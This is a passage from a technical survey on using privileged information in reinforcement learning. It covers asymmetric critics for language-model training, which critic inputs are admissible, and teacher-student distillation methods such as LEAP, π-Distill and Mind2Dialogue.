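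This method needs only a polynomial number of episodes. Its computing time is still quasi-polynomial, which is somewhat worse than polynomial but far better than exponential. Without privileged information, the known guarantees for these problems require a quasi-polynomial number of episodes as well. This is a clear theoretical benefit of privileged information, but it applies to the modified algorithm.

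The guarantee also assumes observability, which means that for any two beliefs, the resulting observation probabilities must differ by at least a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the difference between the beliefs. The required memory length grows as $1/\kappa^4$, so halving $\kappa$ makes it 16 times longer, and the number of possible memories grows exponentially with that length.

The ask-or-guess example does not satisfy this assumption. Users who want A and users who want B send the same opening message, so $\kappa$ is zero. Heaven-Hell does not satisfy it either, because the agent's observations don't depend on heaven's position until it reaches the priest. The guarantee therefore excludes tasks in which the agent learns nothing about the hidden fact until it acts to find out.

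Cai and colleagues tested the method on small, randomly generated problems with two or three states and episodes of five or ten steps. On problems where the history determines the state, it earned more reward than the plain algorithm in seven of eight comparisons, though often by small margins. On problems without that property, their methods earned the highest rewards with few episodes. They acknowledge that scaling up to deep networks would take considerable engineering. Their bound on the number of episodes needed to learn the belief also includes a term that grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, which would make the bound impractically large for a conversation of a thousand tokens.

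### What this leaves open for deep networks

Together, these theories explain why the benefit varies so much between tasks. Privileged information should help when hidden facts shift the return of every action, when the history is hard to interpret, or when the memory loses information that predicts the return. It should help little when the history-only critic already predicts well, which may be why the extra state made no difference in Memory-Four-Rooms.

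Deep networks are harder to analyse because the policy's memory, the critic's features and the policy itself all change during training. Lambrechts and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind their analysis still applies, since a recurrent network's memory is likely to be badly aliased before it has learned what to keep. That is plausible, but the drone experiments of Louette and colleagues don't test it, because all four of their critics received the state and the results therefore can't show how much the state helped. They had also expected the wall to produce the largest differences between the critics, but the state-only critic was only slightly worse there.

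One of Ebi and colleagues' results goes against all three explanations. In Repeat First, the policy did much worse when the critic was given the suit of the first card. In theory, this adds no noise because the suit is already in the history, and the suit is exactly the feature that a critic should find useful. A speculative explanation is that the policy and the critic share a memory network, and a critic that receives the suit no longer has to train that memory to retain it, which hurts the policy.

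The three explanations don't cover how a policy first discovers a useful action. Cai and colleagues add exploration bonuses to their algorithm, but an ordinary critic only evaluates actions the policy already takes. If an assistant never asks a question, its critic gets no examples from which to learn the value of asking, however much information it has about the user's goal.

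## Critics of language models that are shown the answer

Most open language-model projects dropped the critic after DeepSeek-R1 and switched to GRPO's group average, partly to save memory and partly because critics were often poor. Liu and colleagues note that critics tend to fail when rewards are sparse and chains of reasoning are long. *Hista and Numca*, a paper on value estimation in language-model training, reports that PPO's critics degenerate into a coarse group average. Such a critic has learned little more than how hard each problem is, which could be estimated from a few extra samples without a second model. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the critic having to output its prediction in one step, without intermediate reasoning.

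Some of the failures came from the training setup. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* first tests a standard PPO setup on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can already solve, so training should reach a success rate of nearly 100%. Instead, the reward rose and then collapsed. A different clipping rule fixed this when $\lambda$ was 1, but at 0.99 the critic's errors destabilised training again. The critic was predicting values well outside the range from 0 to 1, although the reward was always 0 or 1. Confining the predictions to that range made training stable, and teaching the critic from actual outcomes instead of targets that contained its own earlier predictions made training steadier still.

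Group averages have drawbacks too. They give every token in an answer the same credit, and they make training wait for the slowest answer in each group. Researchers returned to critics in 2026 partly because both problems grow as episodes get longer, and partly because a critic can use information the policy lacks. SWEET-RL had already tried this with a turn-by-turn critic in 2025, and *Le Critique* and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* took up the idea in August 2026. *VASPO* followed in October with a critic that receives the solutions and answers in the training data.

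*Le Critique* points out that the group average is a simple privileged critic. It predicts one answer's reward from the rewards of the other answers, which the policy never receives.

### Why a hint can help when it contains nothing new

A maths problem determines its answer, so seeing the reference answer would not change an ideal critic's prediction, as *Best Practice Critic Optimization* notes. By the law of total variance, the reference answer removes no variance. It can help only because real critics are far from ideal and it makes the prediction easier to learn.

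*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of information a critic needs: what counts as a right answer, and what the policy is likely to write next. A reference answer supplies only the first. A critic given the answer 42 may still be unable to predict whether a particular model, halfway through a particular argument, will reach it.

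Their critic instead receives dozens of the policy's other answers to the same problem, each with its score. These samples help because a real critic doesn't know the policy perfectly, and they show how the policy tends to reason and where it tends to fail. An ideal critic would not need them either, because once the problem and the policy's weights are fixed, one sampled answer carries no information about the next.

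In tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this critic had a lower training loss than one that received the reference answer, and the gap remained at the end of training. Each time the number of other answers doubled, the loss on new problems fell by about 10%. Manvi and colleagues also compared predictions at nine points in each of 16 answers with the success rate of eight fresh continuations from each point. The squared error fell from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of an answer, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle third and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last.

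### Which inputs are admissible

For a language model, the admissibility condition comes down to whether choosing a different next token could have changed the signal.

| What the critic receives | Could the current token change it? | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer or worked solution | No, it was in the dataset beforehand | Yes |
| Grading rubric | No, if its author has not read this answer | Yes |
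| Solved Sudoku grid | No, the puzzle fixes it | Yes |
| Other answers in the group, with their scores | No, the policy sampled them separately | Yes |
| The answer's own later tokens | Yes, each token affects what follows | No |
| The verifier's feedback on this answer | Yes | No |

The critic can be shown the other answers only if its input excludes the answer it is evaluating. GRPO breaks this rule because the average it subtracts includes every reward in the group. This does little harm, because with $K$ answers the advantage is exactly $(K-1)/K$ times what it would be if GRPO averaged only the other answers' rewards, so the update is smaller but has the same direction.

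A critic that sees later tokens can prevent the agent from learning which action is better, even if those tokens don't include the reward. Suppose that the critic in the ask-or-guess example can read the rest of the conversation but doesn't have the user's goal. If the text contains a reply from the user, the assistant must have asked, and the critic predicts 0.9, the average reward for asking. If there is no reply, the assistant guessed, and the critic predicts 0.5, the average reward for guessing. Asking and guessing then both have an average advantage of zero, so the assistant never learns that asking is better by 0.4.

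Feedback on the finished answer is even worse, because it usually reveals the reward. Manvi and colleagues trained three critics to reproduce the same target predictions and gave one of them the complete answer and its reward. That critic's training error fell to zero, but on held-out data its token-by-token predictions did not correlate with those of the team's own critic. The correlation was 0.57 for a critic without extra information and 0.70 for one with the reference answer.

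Whether the critic may use a piece of information depends on which token it is evaluating. In one of *Le Critique*'s tasks, the policy has up to three attempts at a formal proof and receives the compiler's response after each. The response to the first attempt depends on that attempt's tokens, so the critic must not use it to evaluate them. The critic can use it to evaluate the second attempt's tokens, because by then the response is part of the history, which the policy also has.

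Outcomes can also leak through the critic's weights, because a critic that has already trained on an answer's reward may have memorized it. *Le Critique* therefore computes the advantages for each answer before adding that answer to the critic's training data.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a less obvious case. The policy is itself a reward model in training. It reads a solution to a maths problem and picks the first step that contains a mistake. A fixed language model then scores the picks for about 13 solutions in a row. Each score also depends on the earlier picks, so a pick affects the scores that come after it. The critic predicts the total of those later scores, and its inputs include encodings of the later solutions.

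The critic can see later solutions because they are fixed inputs, like the later job arrivals in the load-balancing experiment of Mao and colleagues. The solutions come from an existing dataset in random order, and their text stays the same whichever step the policy picks. The later scores depend on the current pick, so they would be inadmissible, and the critic doesn't receive them.

### Higher rewards in training

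*Le Critique*, by researchers at the AI company Mistral, compares the group average, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic in training a 4-billion-parameter model. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the critics served only as baselines, so privileged information could help only by making the updates less noisy. There were three kinds of task:

- Reasoning Gym is a mixture of computer-generated reasoning problems. The critic received the correct answer. The researchers ran it with one answer per problem and with groups of eight.
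- In CodeIO, the policy predicts what a program will output, or finds an input that produces a given output. The critic received the three other answers in the group and their scores.
- In Sudoku, the policy fills one empty cell per turn, in episodes of up to 32,768 tokens. The critic received the solved grid.

The researchers also measured explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for:

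$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the answer and $V$ is the critic's prediction at a token. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the critic predicts no better than a constant.

| Task | Final training reward, highest first | Gain in explained variance from privileged information |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, single answers | Privileged critic, ordinary critic | Positive |
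| Reasoning Gym, groups of 8 | Privileged critic, ordinary critic, group average | Smallest |
| CodeIO, groups of 4 | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic | Positive |
| Sudoku, groups of 4 | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic | Largest |

The gain in reward over the ordinary critic was also smallest for Reasoning Gym in groups of eight and largest for Sudoku. A wrong digit in a Sudoku may not visibly break a rule until many turns later. To evaluate a half-filled grid, an ordinary critic has to work out whether any full solution still fits it, which means solving much of the puzzle. A critic with the solved grid only has to compare the cells. *Le Critique* suggests that the long episodes also contributed to the large gain on Sudoku.

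The paper's other proposal, TETHER, suggests a further reason. It mixes the group average with an ordinary critic's prediction, giving more weight to whichever has predicted rewards better in earlier batches. The critic ended up with more weight on Sudoku than on any other task, even though training with the ordinary critic alone went worst there. The researchers think the critic harmed training early, before it had learned to predict rewards, and the policy never caught up. If so, the solved grid may have helped largely by making the critic usable almost from the start.

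The two kinds of critic used the same hardware and settings, so the comparison between them is fair. The comparison with the group average is less fair because the critics needed extra machines (on Sudoku, six machines with eight GPUs each, compared with four). Each result is the reward on the training tasks, averaged over only two or three runs.

### What happens on new problems

Higher training reward can just mean that the policy has fitted the training problems more closely. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* tracked both training reward and accuracy on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, with accuracy averaged over 32 answers per problem.

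In the test with 1,460 problems, giving the critic the reference answer raised its explained variance and made the training reward climb faster. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and began to fall when accuracy with the ordinary critic had not yet dropped. The run generated about 1.5 million answers, or more than 1,000 per problem, so the model had ample opportunity to overfit.

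The policy did not receive the answer directly from the critic. More likely, it fitted the small dataset sooner and so began to overfit sooner. The same study found this pattern without any privileged information. With a $\lambda$ of 0.99, the policy learned fastest but then declined markedly on AIME 2025, while a $\lambda$ of 1 was slower and avoided the decline.

With about 40,300 training problems, showing the critic the reference answer sped up training and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. Worked solutions gave a modest improvement, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one. The benefit of a better critic on new problems therefore depends partly on the number of training problems.

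In a third test, a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric, and the critic received the same rubric. The critic's explained variance rose, but the policy did no better. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy for the difference to matter.

### Better predictions where little is left to decide

Wei and colleagues found the widest gap between how much the answer improved the critic's predictions and how much it changed the policy's accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, and compared an ordinary critic with one that received the reference answer and a worked solution. After 100 training steps, the privileged critic explained 97% of the variance at the last token and the ordinary critic 53%. Yet the policies' best accuracy on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 percentage points at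 any batch size from 16 to 4,096. Their average accuracy on five other benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points.

Where the gain occurs explains much of this. The two critics did almost equally well near the start of an answer, and the gap widened only as the answer went on. At the last token, a critic with the reference answer only has to check whether the policy's result matches it, but by then the policy has already made every choice that mattered.

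Removing noise at the end of an answer also helps less than removing it earlier. Once the policy has reached a result, the remaining tokens are usually almost certain, and almost certain choices contribute little to the gradient, whatever their advantage. For a choice between two tokens, the average squared size of the update per unit of advantage is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This product is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%.

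A reference answer helps most when the critic can compare it with unfinished work. In Sudoku the critic can do this from the first digit, but a short maths solution may contain nothing to compare until the last line. Other answers to the same problem are informative earlier, which fits the large improvement that Manvi and colleagues measured in the first and middle thirds. The gains on AIME 2025 in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* may have a similar cause, though nobody has tested this. Its policies could write up to 24,000 tokens, and long chains of reasoning often reach a tentative result well before the end.

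A single figure for explained variance doesn't show these differences. It can be high because the critic has learned which problems are hard, which the group average also captures. It also depends on the critic's prediction target. In the 1,460-problem test, explained variance quickly approached 1 when the target included the critic's own earlier predictions, but the policy's training remained unstable.

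The result of Wei and colleagues does not always hold for maths either. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) reports that, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, policies trained with a privileged critic had the highest accuracy on all five of its maths benchmarks. Explained variance was also higher from early in training. Some of the disagreement may come from how Wei and colleagues compared runs. They took the best checkpoint from each 400-step run, so a critic that only helped the policy reach the same accuracy sooner would have shown no benefit.

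### How much the update relies on the critic

A better prediction helps more when the update bootstraps, because the prediction then also determines which tokens get the credit. In the maths comparison by Wei and colleagues, the privileged critic had a limited role because their formula for $\lambda$ gave the actual reward a weight of about 51% even at the first token of a long answer.

Manvi and colleagues varied this reliance directly. They trained each critic once, on a large set of existing answers, and froze it. They then trained the policy on just 1,024 new answers. The accuracies on AIME 2025 were:

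| Critic | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| With other answers and their scores | 16.56% | 29.27% |

The model scored 9.48% before training and 18.96% after GRPO. With one-step errors ($\lambda = 0$), which rely entirely on the critic, training with the ordinary critic barely improved the model, while the privileged critic gave by far the best result. The other three benchmarks showed the same pattern at $\lambda = 0$.

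Manvi and colleagues attribute the lack of a gain at 0.99 to the update relying mostly on actual rewards. This can't be the whole explanation for long answers, which could run to 32,000 tokens. At 0.99, the reward has a weight of 37% for a token 100 places from the end but only 0.004% for one 1,000 places from the end. Most tokens in a long answer would get credit for how the prediction changed over roughly the next hundred tokens. Spreading credit over that many tokens would waste much of the advantage of a critic that can identify the exact step where an argument went wrong.

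This is the strongest evidence that a better prediction can make a better policy, but the setting is narrow. The critic never had to keep up with a changing policy, as it would in a normal training run, and GRPO did not have the large set of earlier answers. The two critics learned from the same data, so the comparison between them is fairer than the comparison with GRPO.

A little bootstrapping may be enough to help. *Le Critique* also tried $\lambda = 0.999888$ on Reasoning Gym. With this value, the final reward keeps about 40% of its weight after 8,192 tokens. Rewards rose significantly with both the ordinary and the privileged critic.

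### Batch size, episode length and cost

Less noise should matter most when each update uses few answers. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an update follows the true gradient, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the agreement that remains with unlimited data. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers $c$. Suppose that $c$ is 1 and a better critic halves $\nu$ from 1,000 to 500. With 64 answers per update, agreement rises from 0.25 to 0.34, a gain of more than a third. With 4,096 answers, it rises only from 0.90 to 0.94.

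The privileged critic made little difference even with 16 answers per update, so batch size alone does not explain the result. By this formula, cutting the noise to a quarter has the same effect as quadrupling the batch. Going from 16 to 64 answers raised accuracy on the held-out problems from 43.2% to 47.3%, partly, no doubt, because larger batches cover more problems. The critic's effect was less than one point, which suggests that seeing the reference answer and solution removed little of the noise that mattered.

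Noise grows with episode length. In a simulated running task, Wei and colleagues measured a GRPO noise level of 144 for episodes of 5 actions and 4,032 for episodes of 200. A privileged critic should therefore help more in long tasks, which is consistent with the Sudoku result.

Whether the critic is worth training depends on the number of episodes per update. For agents at a computer terminal, PPO with 128 episodes per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time, 91 GPU-hours against 342. Those figures leave out about 50 GPU-hours of initial training for the critic, which several runs shared, but PPO would still use less time if all 50 hours were counted toward one run. With 2,048 episodes per update, the two methods performed about equally well, and GRPO used 18–29% less computing time.

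The critics in the terminal experiments received the hidden tests and the target state of the machine. But Wei and colleagues compared privileged and ordinary critics only in maths, so an ordinary critic might have achieved much of the saving in the terminal experiments.

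## Teachers that know what the student cannot see

A critic can only score actions that the policy has already tried. A teacher avoids this limit by choosing the actions itself. In robotics, engineers often train a teacher policy on the true state first, which is much easier than training one on observation histories. They then train a student policy to produce the same actions from its observations alone. Researchers call this expert distillation, or sometimes "learning by cheating".

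### The imitation gap

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action. A student minimizes it by matching the teacher's average behaviour over all the states that fit its history:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$$

The asymmetric policy gradient theorem also averages over the belief, but it averages the values of actions, and this formula averages the teacher's choices. In the ask-or-guess example, the two averages come out very differently:

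| First action | Average of the teacher's choices | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0 | 0.9 |
| Guess A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guess B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This is why the student learns to guess and earns only 0.5. More data won't help, and neither will having the teacher comment on the student's own attempts. If the student happens to ask a question, the teacher can show it what to deliver after the reply, but for the opening message the teacher always advises delivering something at once.

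*Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) defines the imitation gap as the teacher's return minus the student's, averaged over the steps of an episode. Here the teacher earns 1 and the student 0.5, so the total gap is 0.5. The best policy without access to the goal earns 0.9, so 0.1 of the gap is unavoidable. The student loses the other 0.4 by copying the teacher.

The loss can be much larger. In the tiger problem, a teacher that can see behind the doors opens the right one and earns 10. Its student never listens, opens a door at random and loses 45 on average. The teacher's actions show which door is best in each state, but not how large the penalty is for opening the wrong one.

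Distillation can fail even when the task doesn't require gathering information. Cai and colleagues construct a problem with one step, two states, two observations and two actions. Even with unlimited data, a student that minimizes any standard measure of mismatch with the teacher falls short of the best policy by nearly $(1-\kappa)/4$, where $\kappa$ is the observability fraction from their earlier guarantee. At $\kappa = 0.5$ that is about 0.125, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. The student can't copy the teacher because the teacher acts differently in each state and the student can't be sure which state it is in.

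### When copying is safe

Cai and colleagues also identify a condition under which distillation works. Their deterministic filter condition has two parts:

- the first observation determines the first state;
- after that, the previous state, the latest action and the new observation together determine the new state.

A student can then track the state throughout the episode. Its belief always puts all the probability on one state, so the average above has only one term and the student can do exactly what the teacher does. The condition covers tasks with a fixed starting state and no randomness in how the state changes, however poor the observations are. It also covers tasks where each observation can come from only one state, and tasks where some number of recent observations and actions reveals the state, even if nobody knows that number in advance.

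The resulting method trains a decoder to work out the state, then feeds its output to the teacher's policy. If the decoder makes any mistake in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes, the student loses at most $H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and each step earns a reward of at most 1. With 50 steps and mistakes in one episode per thousand, the loss is at most 0.05 out of a possible 50. The number of episodes needed and the computing time both grow polynomially. The same paper's belief-weighted critic needs quasi-polynomial computing time, but it covers tasks where distillation fails.

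The ask-or-guess example violates the first part of the condition, because the opening message fits both goals. The second part holds, since the goal never changes, but that doesn't help an assistant that doesn't know which goal it started with. With a maths problem, a student capable of the reasoning can in principle copy a teacher that has seen the answer.

### Walking robots and motor noise

Many robot tasks almost meet the condition, because the camera shows nearly everything. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case with a simple model in which each observation identifies the state with probability $1-\delta$ and can otherwise be anything.

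If the state changes predictably, each observation reduces the student's uncertainty about the state, and that uncertainty never grows again. A student that uses its whole history is unsure only near the start, and its total loss stays proportional to $\delta$ regardless of the episode's length.

Random changes in the state make old observations less useful, and if the state is redrawn at every step, a longer memory doesn't help. With $\delta = 0.05$, the student misreads one observation in twenty on average, so it has a 64% chance of at least one misreading in 20 steps, and each misreading can make it act differently from the teacher. This case is easy for ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for the best action under uncertainty and doesn't have to reproduce the teacher's behaviour.

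Song and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated walker, dog and humanoid. The teachers learned from the true state. The students normally received the last three camera images and learned by either behaviour cloning, which copies recordings of the teacher, or DAgger, an older imitation method in which the student acts and the teacher labels the situations the student gets into. They compared these students with agents trained by reinforcement learning from images, without privileged information, and averaged each result over five runs.

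Without motor noise, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and took less time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning did about as well only on the walker. When the researchers added random noise to the motors of the humanoid and the dog, the gap between DAgger and reinforcement learning narrowed, and reinforcement learning did better at the higher noise levels. Longer stacks of images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger, as the theory predicts.

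Another check supports the theory less well. Song and colleagues estimated how much is lost by using a short stack of images instead of a long one. Reinforcement learning should struggle more where this loss is larger. The loss was largest for the dog, yet reinforcement learning came closest to the best result there. The noise result is solid for these tasks, but the explanation for it is less certain.

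They also found that simply training the teacher with more noise can improve the student. For robots with a noise level of 0.2, some teachers trained at higher levels produced better students than a teacher trained at exactly 0.2, so the best-performing teacher is not always the best one to copy. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. A teacher used to noisy motors tends to act similarly in similar states, so it matters less if the student confuses them.

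Neither side of the main comparison used a privileged critic, so these experiments can't show whether a teacher or a critic makes better use of the state. They also leave out tasks in which the agent must actively gather information. Song and colleagues consider more demanding methods, such as asymmetric actor-critic, fundamentally necessary for those tasks.

### Corrections that leave out the secret

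With a language model as the teacher, engineers can try something that is hard with a robot: ask it to use the secret without giving it away. This is the idea behind LEAP, which Choudhury and Sodhi presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It works as follows:

1. The student learns the basics from demonstrations.
2. It attempts the training tasks, writing a reason and an action at each step.
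3. When it fails, the teacher (usually GPT-4o) receives the transcript and the privileged information and rewrites the reasons and actions at the steps that need correcting. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the secret.
4. Engineers fine-tune the student on the corrections collected so far, then return to step 2.

In one ALFWorld game, the student searches every drawer for a phone that is on desk 1. Without mentioning desk 1, the teacher advises searching the desks first, because people commonly leave phones there. The student can apply this advice in other games.

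| Benchmark | What the teacher knows | Student before | Student at its best | GPT-4o without the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Where the objects are and the best actions | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop (finding a product that fits a request) | The product's attributes, the price limit and an example that fits | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode Bash (file operations by typed command) | The correct command | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

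The student had 8 billion parameters on the first two benchmarks and 70 billion on the third, where an 8-billion-parameter student reached only 49.9%. The paper's title describes the student as better than its teacher, based on the last column, which gives GPT-4o's results without the privileged information. The student therefore beat the model behind the teacher, but this doesn't show that it beat the teacher with that information.

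On ALFWorld, the privileged information mattered more than the teacher's strength. When the 8-billion-parameter model served as its own teacher, with that information in its prompt, its score rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then to 91.8%, the same score it reached with GPT-4o as the teacher.

Choudhury and Sodhi also varied how freely the teacher could use the secret, with five prompts and one round of training for each. The student's success rate was 73.1% at the lowest level, 91% at the middle one and 5.2% at the highest, below its starting rate of 65.7%. At the highest level, the teacher chose correct actions but stated the secret in its reasons. A student trained on such reasons presumably learns to state locations it cannot know.

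Their analysis makes the trade-off explicit. For episodes of $T$ steps, with $J$ the average return as before, at least one student found in $N$ rounds satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{student}})}{T} \ge \frac{J(\pi_{\text{teacher}})}{T} - H_E\,(\epsilon + \gamma_N)$$

Here $H_E$ is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the return, $\epsilon$ is the average distance between the teacher's choices and the closest match any student can achieve, and $\gamma_N$ shrinks with more rounds. More privileged information raises the teacher's return but also raises $\epsilon$. In the ask-or-guess example, the teacher earns 1, a wrong guess reduces the return by 1, and the closest match is 1 away, so the bound guarantees a return of only 0.

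The remedy they propose is a constrained teacher, which stays close to what the same teacher would do without the secret. In practice, one would sample several responses and favour those with a high value of

$$\log \pi_E(a \mid h,s) + \lambda \log \pi_E(a \mid h)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the teacher and $\lambda$ sets how much its uninformed judgement counts. Suppose that the informed teacher delivers the right thing 98% of the time, and asks or delivers the wrong thing 1% of the time each. Without the secret, it asks 90% of the time and makes each guess 5% of the time. Weighting its choices by this formula, it asks 15% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 77% with $\lambda = 2$. The remedy therefore works only if the teacher already knows to ask when it is uninformed. If it would guess in the student's position, the constraint has no asking to restore.

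LEAP's experiments only approximate this with prompts, because GPT-4o's probabilities weren't available. Wrong guesses also do less harm in these experiments than in the ask-or-guess example, where a wrong guess ends the conversation. Every guess in a search also gathers information, so an agent that looks on the wrong desk loses a step but learns that the phone isn't there.

### One model as both teacher and student

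Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models and show only the actions, which makes those models hard to copy. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) turned the visible actions into hints. They made three kinds of hint from successful runs by a large DeepSeek model: the full list of tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, and a summary written by the model in training.

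That model plays both roles with the same weights. It acts as the teacher when its prompt contains the hint and as the student when it doesn't. The main method, π-Distill, trains both together:

1. The teacher attempts a task several times with the hint, and each attempt earns a reward.
2. One part of the update makes the teacher's successful actions more likely, with a penalty for straying from what the student would do.
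3. The other part uses the same attempts to make the successful actions more likely without the hint.

A weight $\alpha$ divides the update between teacher and student. Training the teacher matters because a hint doesn't automatically help. In some cases, the untrained model did worse with a hint than without one, and only learned to benefit from hints during training.

The table gives success rates for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs. TravelPlanner tests planning with tools. In τ-Bench, the assistant serves a simulated customer and has to get some of the facts from the conversation. Training covered only the retail part of τ-Bench, so the airline part tests transfer.

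| Training | TravelPlanner | τ-Bench retail | τ-Bench airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 23.9% | 6.7% |
| Copying the large model, reasoning included, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% | 8.0% |
| π-Distill, equal weights | 41.1% | 30.6% | 7.3% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5% | 27.3% | 14.0% |

π-Distill did better than a standard recipe that had access to the hidden reasoning, which is impressive. The margin on retail is small, though, and these are the best configurations of each method, with three kinds of hint to choose from. The airline test has only 50 tasks, so its figures are rough.

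For π-Distill, hints usually worked less well the more they changed the model's behaviour. When only the student part of the update was active, hints containing only the tool names gave the best results on τ-Bench. Penaloza and colleagues attribute this to the small difference between teacher and student. The imitation gap may also contribute, though they did not test this. A teacher that sees the tools' arguments can look up an order without asking the customer for the details, whereas one that sees only the tool names still has to get them from the conversation.

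Hints also left traces in the wording. Teacher and student differed very widely on tokens that referred to the privileged information, such as "hint". The researchers penalized frequent use of these tokens, but this made little difference to the final results. That suggests the traces did little harm to performance, but it is weaker evidence about leaks that don't contain a telltale word, such as a customer's address that appears before the customer has given it.

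### On-policy self-distillation

In the second method in the table, the student makes the attempts. The hinted model then goes through them and indicates how likely it would have been to write each token. Penaloza and colleagues maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{student}}[R] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the reward. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi_{\text{student}} - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}$ over what the student writes. It penalizes the student for choices that the teacher finds unlikely.

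Keeping the reward in the objective narrows the imitation gap without closing it. Take the informed teacher from before, which asks 1% of the time and delivers the wrong thing 1% of the time, and suppose that it never changes. The best student policy under this objective is then:

| $\beta$ | Share of conversations in which the student asks | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.79 |
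| 0.25 | 20% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.54 |

Penaloza and colleagues tested the same four penalty values on their own tasks. Across both methods, a penalty above zero was important for the best result in 17 of 21 configurations. So a penalty that helps when the student could have worked out the hint can hurt when the student has to ask. In real training the teacher would also change, because it shares the student's weights, and it might start to ask as the student does.

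*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same kind of objective, with feedback as the privileged information. If a program fails a test with an error on line 12, the model rescores its own answer with the error message in its prompt and gives lower probability to the tokens that caused the error. Comparing these probabilities with the student's original ones locates the mistake, without any model having to write a correct solution first. The paper reports that the self-teacher improves during training and that the method works better with stronger models. Penaloza and colleagues saw a similar pattern on search tasks outside their training domain, where self-distillation made a 4-billion-parameter model worse and an 8-billion-parameter model better.

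### A teacher that sees the simulated user's mind

In Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, the secret is the user's state of mind, which brings distillation very close to the ask-or-guess example. Their simulator produces each turn of a conversation in four steps:

1. It updates a written record of the user's state, including values, unresolved goals, current worries and mood.
2. A simulated user writes a message based on that record.
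3. An assistant called the Oracle reads the conversation and the record, then replies.
4. The student learns to produce the Oracle's reply from the conversation alone.

The training data contained 3,312 dialogue examples and 4,932 questions and answers about the simulated users. The table shows the change in three models' scores, in percentage points. PrefEval tests whether a reply respects a preference the user expressed earlier, directly or indirectly. ToMi and BigToM test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. A model gets credit for a BigToM story only if it answers correctly both when a character notices a change and when the character misses it.

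| Model | PrefEval, written replies | ToMi | BigToM, beliefs | BigToM, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +33.4 | +1.8 | +13.0 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +40.9 | +7.0 | +24.8 | +17.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +26.6 | +2.2 | −8.2 | −7.0 |

The gains on PrefEval are large, and Llama's came from the Oracle's replies. Training on the dialogues alone raised Llama's score from 24.5% to 66.0%, while training on the questions and answers alone lowered it to 22.7%. For theory of mind, the questions and answers helped more than the dialogues, and mixing the two helped most.

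OLMo's decline on BigToM shows that a model can get better at serving a user's preferences while getting worse at working out what people believe. The Oracle may have contributed, since it always knows what the user thinks and so never demonstrates how to act without knowing. But it can't fully explain the decline, because Qwen and Llama improved on the same data.

These comparisons also don't show how much of the gain came from the Oracle's access to the record. They compare the trained models with the original ones and with other methods, and some of the gain might have come from any good set of long, personal conversations. The natural control would be an Oracle that replies to the same users without access to the record.

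Wang and colleagues state that the student's best policy is the Oracle's replies averaged over the states that fit the conversation, which is the formula at the start of this section. This is desirable when the conversation contains clues to the user's state, because the student learns to read them, but without clues the student learns to reply as though it knew the state. Suppose that 70% of the simulated users who ask for help with a resignation letter are burnt out and the rest have a better offer. The Oracle consoles the first group and congratulates the second without asking any questions. Its student consoles a random 70% of these users and congratulates the other 30%, and so misjudges 42% of them.

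The evaluation would not catch this. PrefEval's preferences are already in the conversation, so a student that reads carefully has no need to ask. Human reviewers passed 98% of a sample of 1,240 conversations, but their criteria included whether the reply was consistent with the user's hidden state. A reply that relied on something the user had never mentioned could easily pass that test. LEAP checks for such leaks, but the published filters don't. Wang and colleagues leave to future work methods that actively draw out a user's intentions.

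### Choosing between a teacher and a critic

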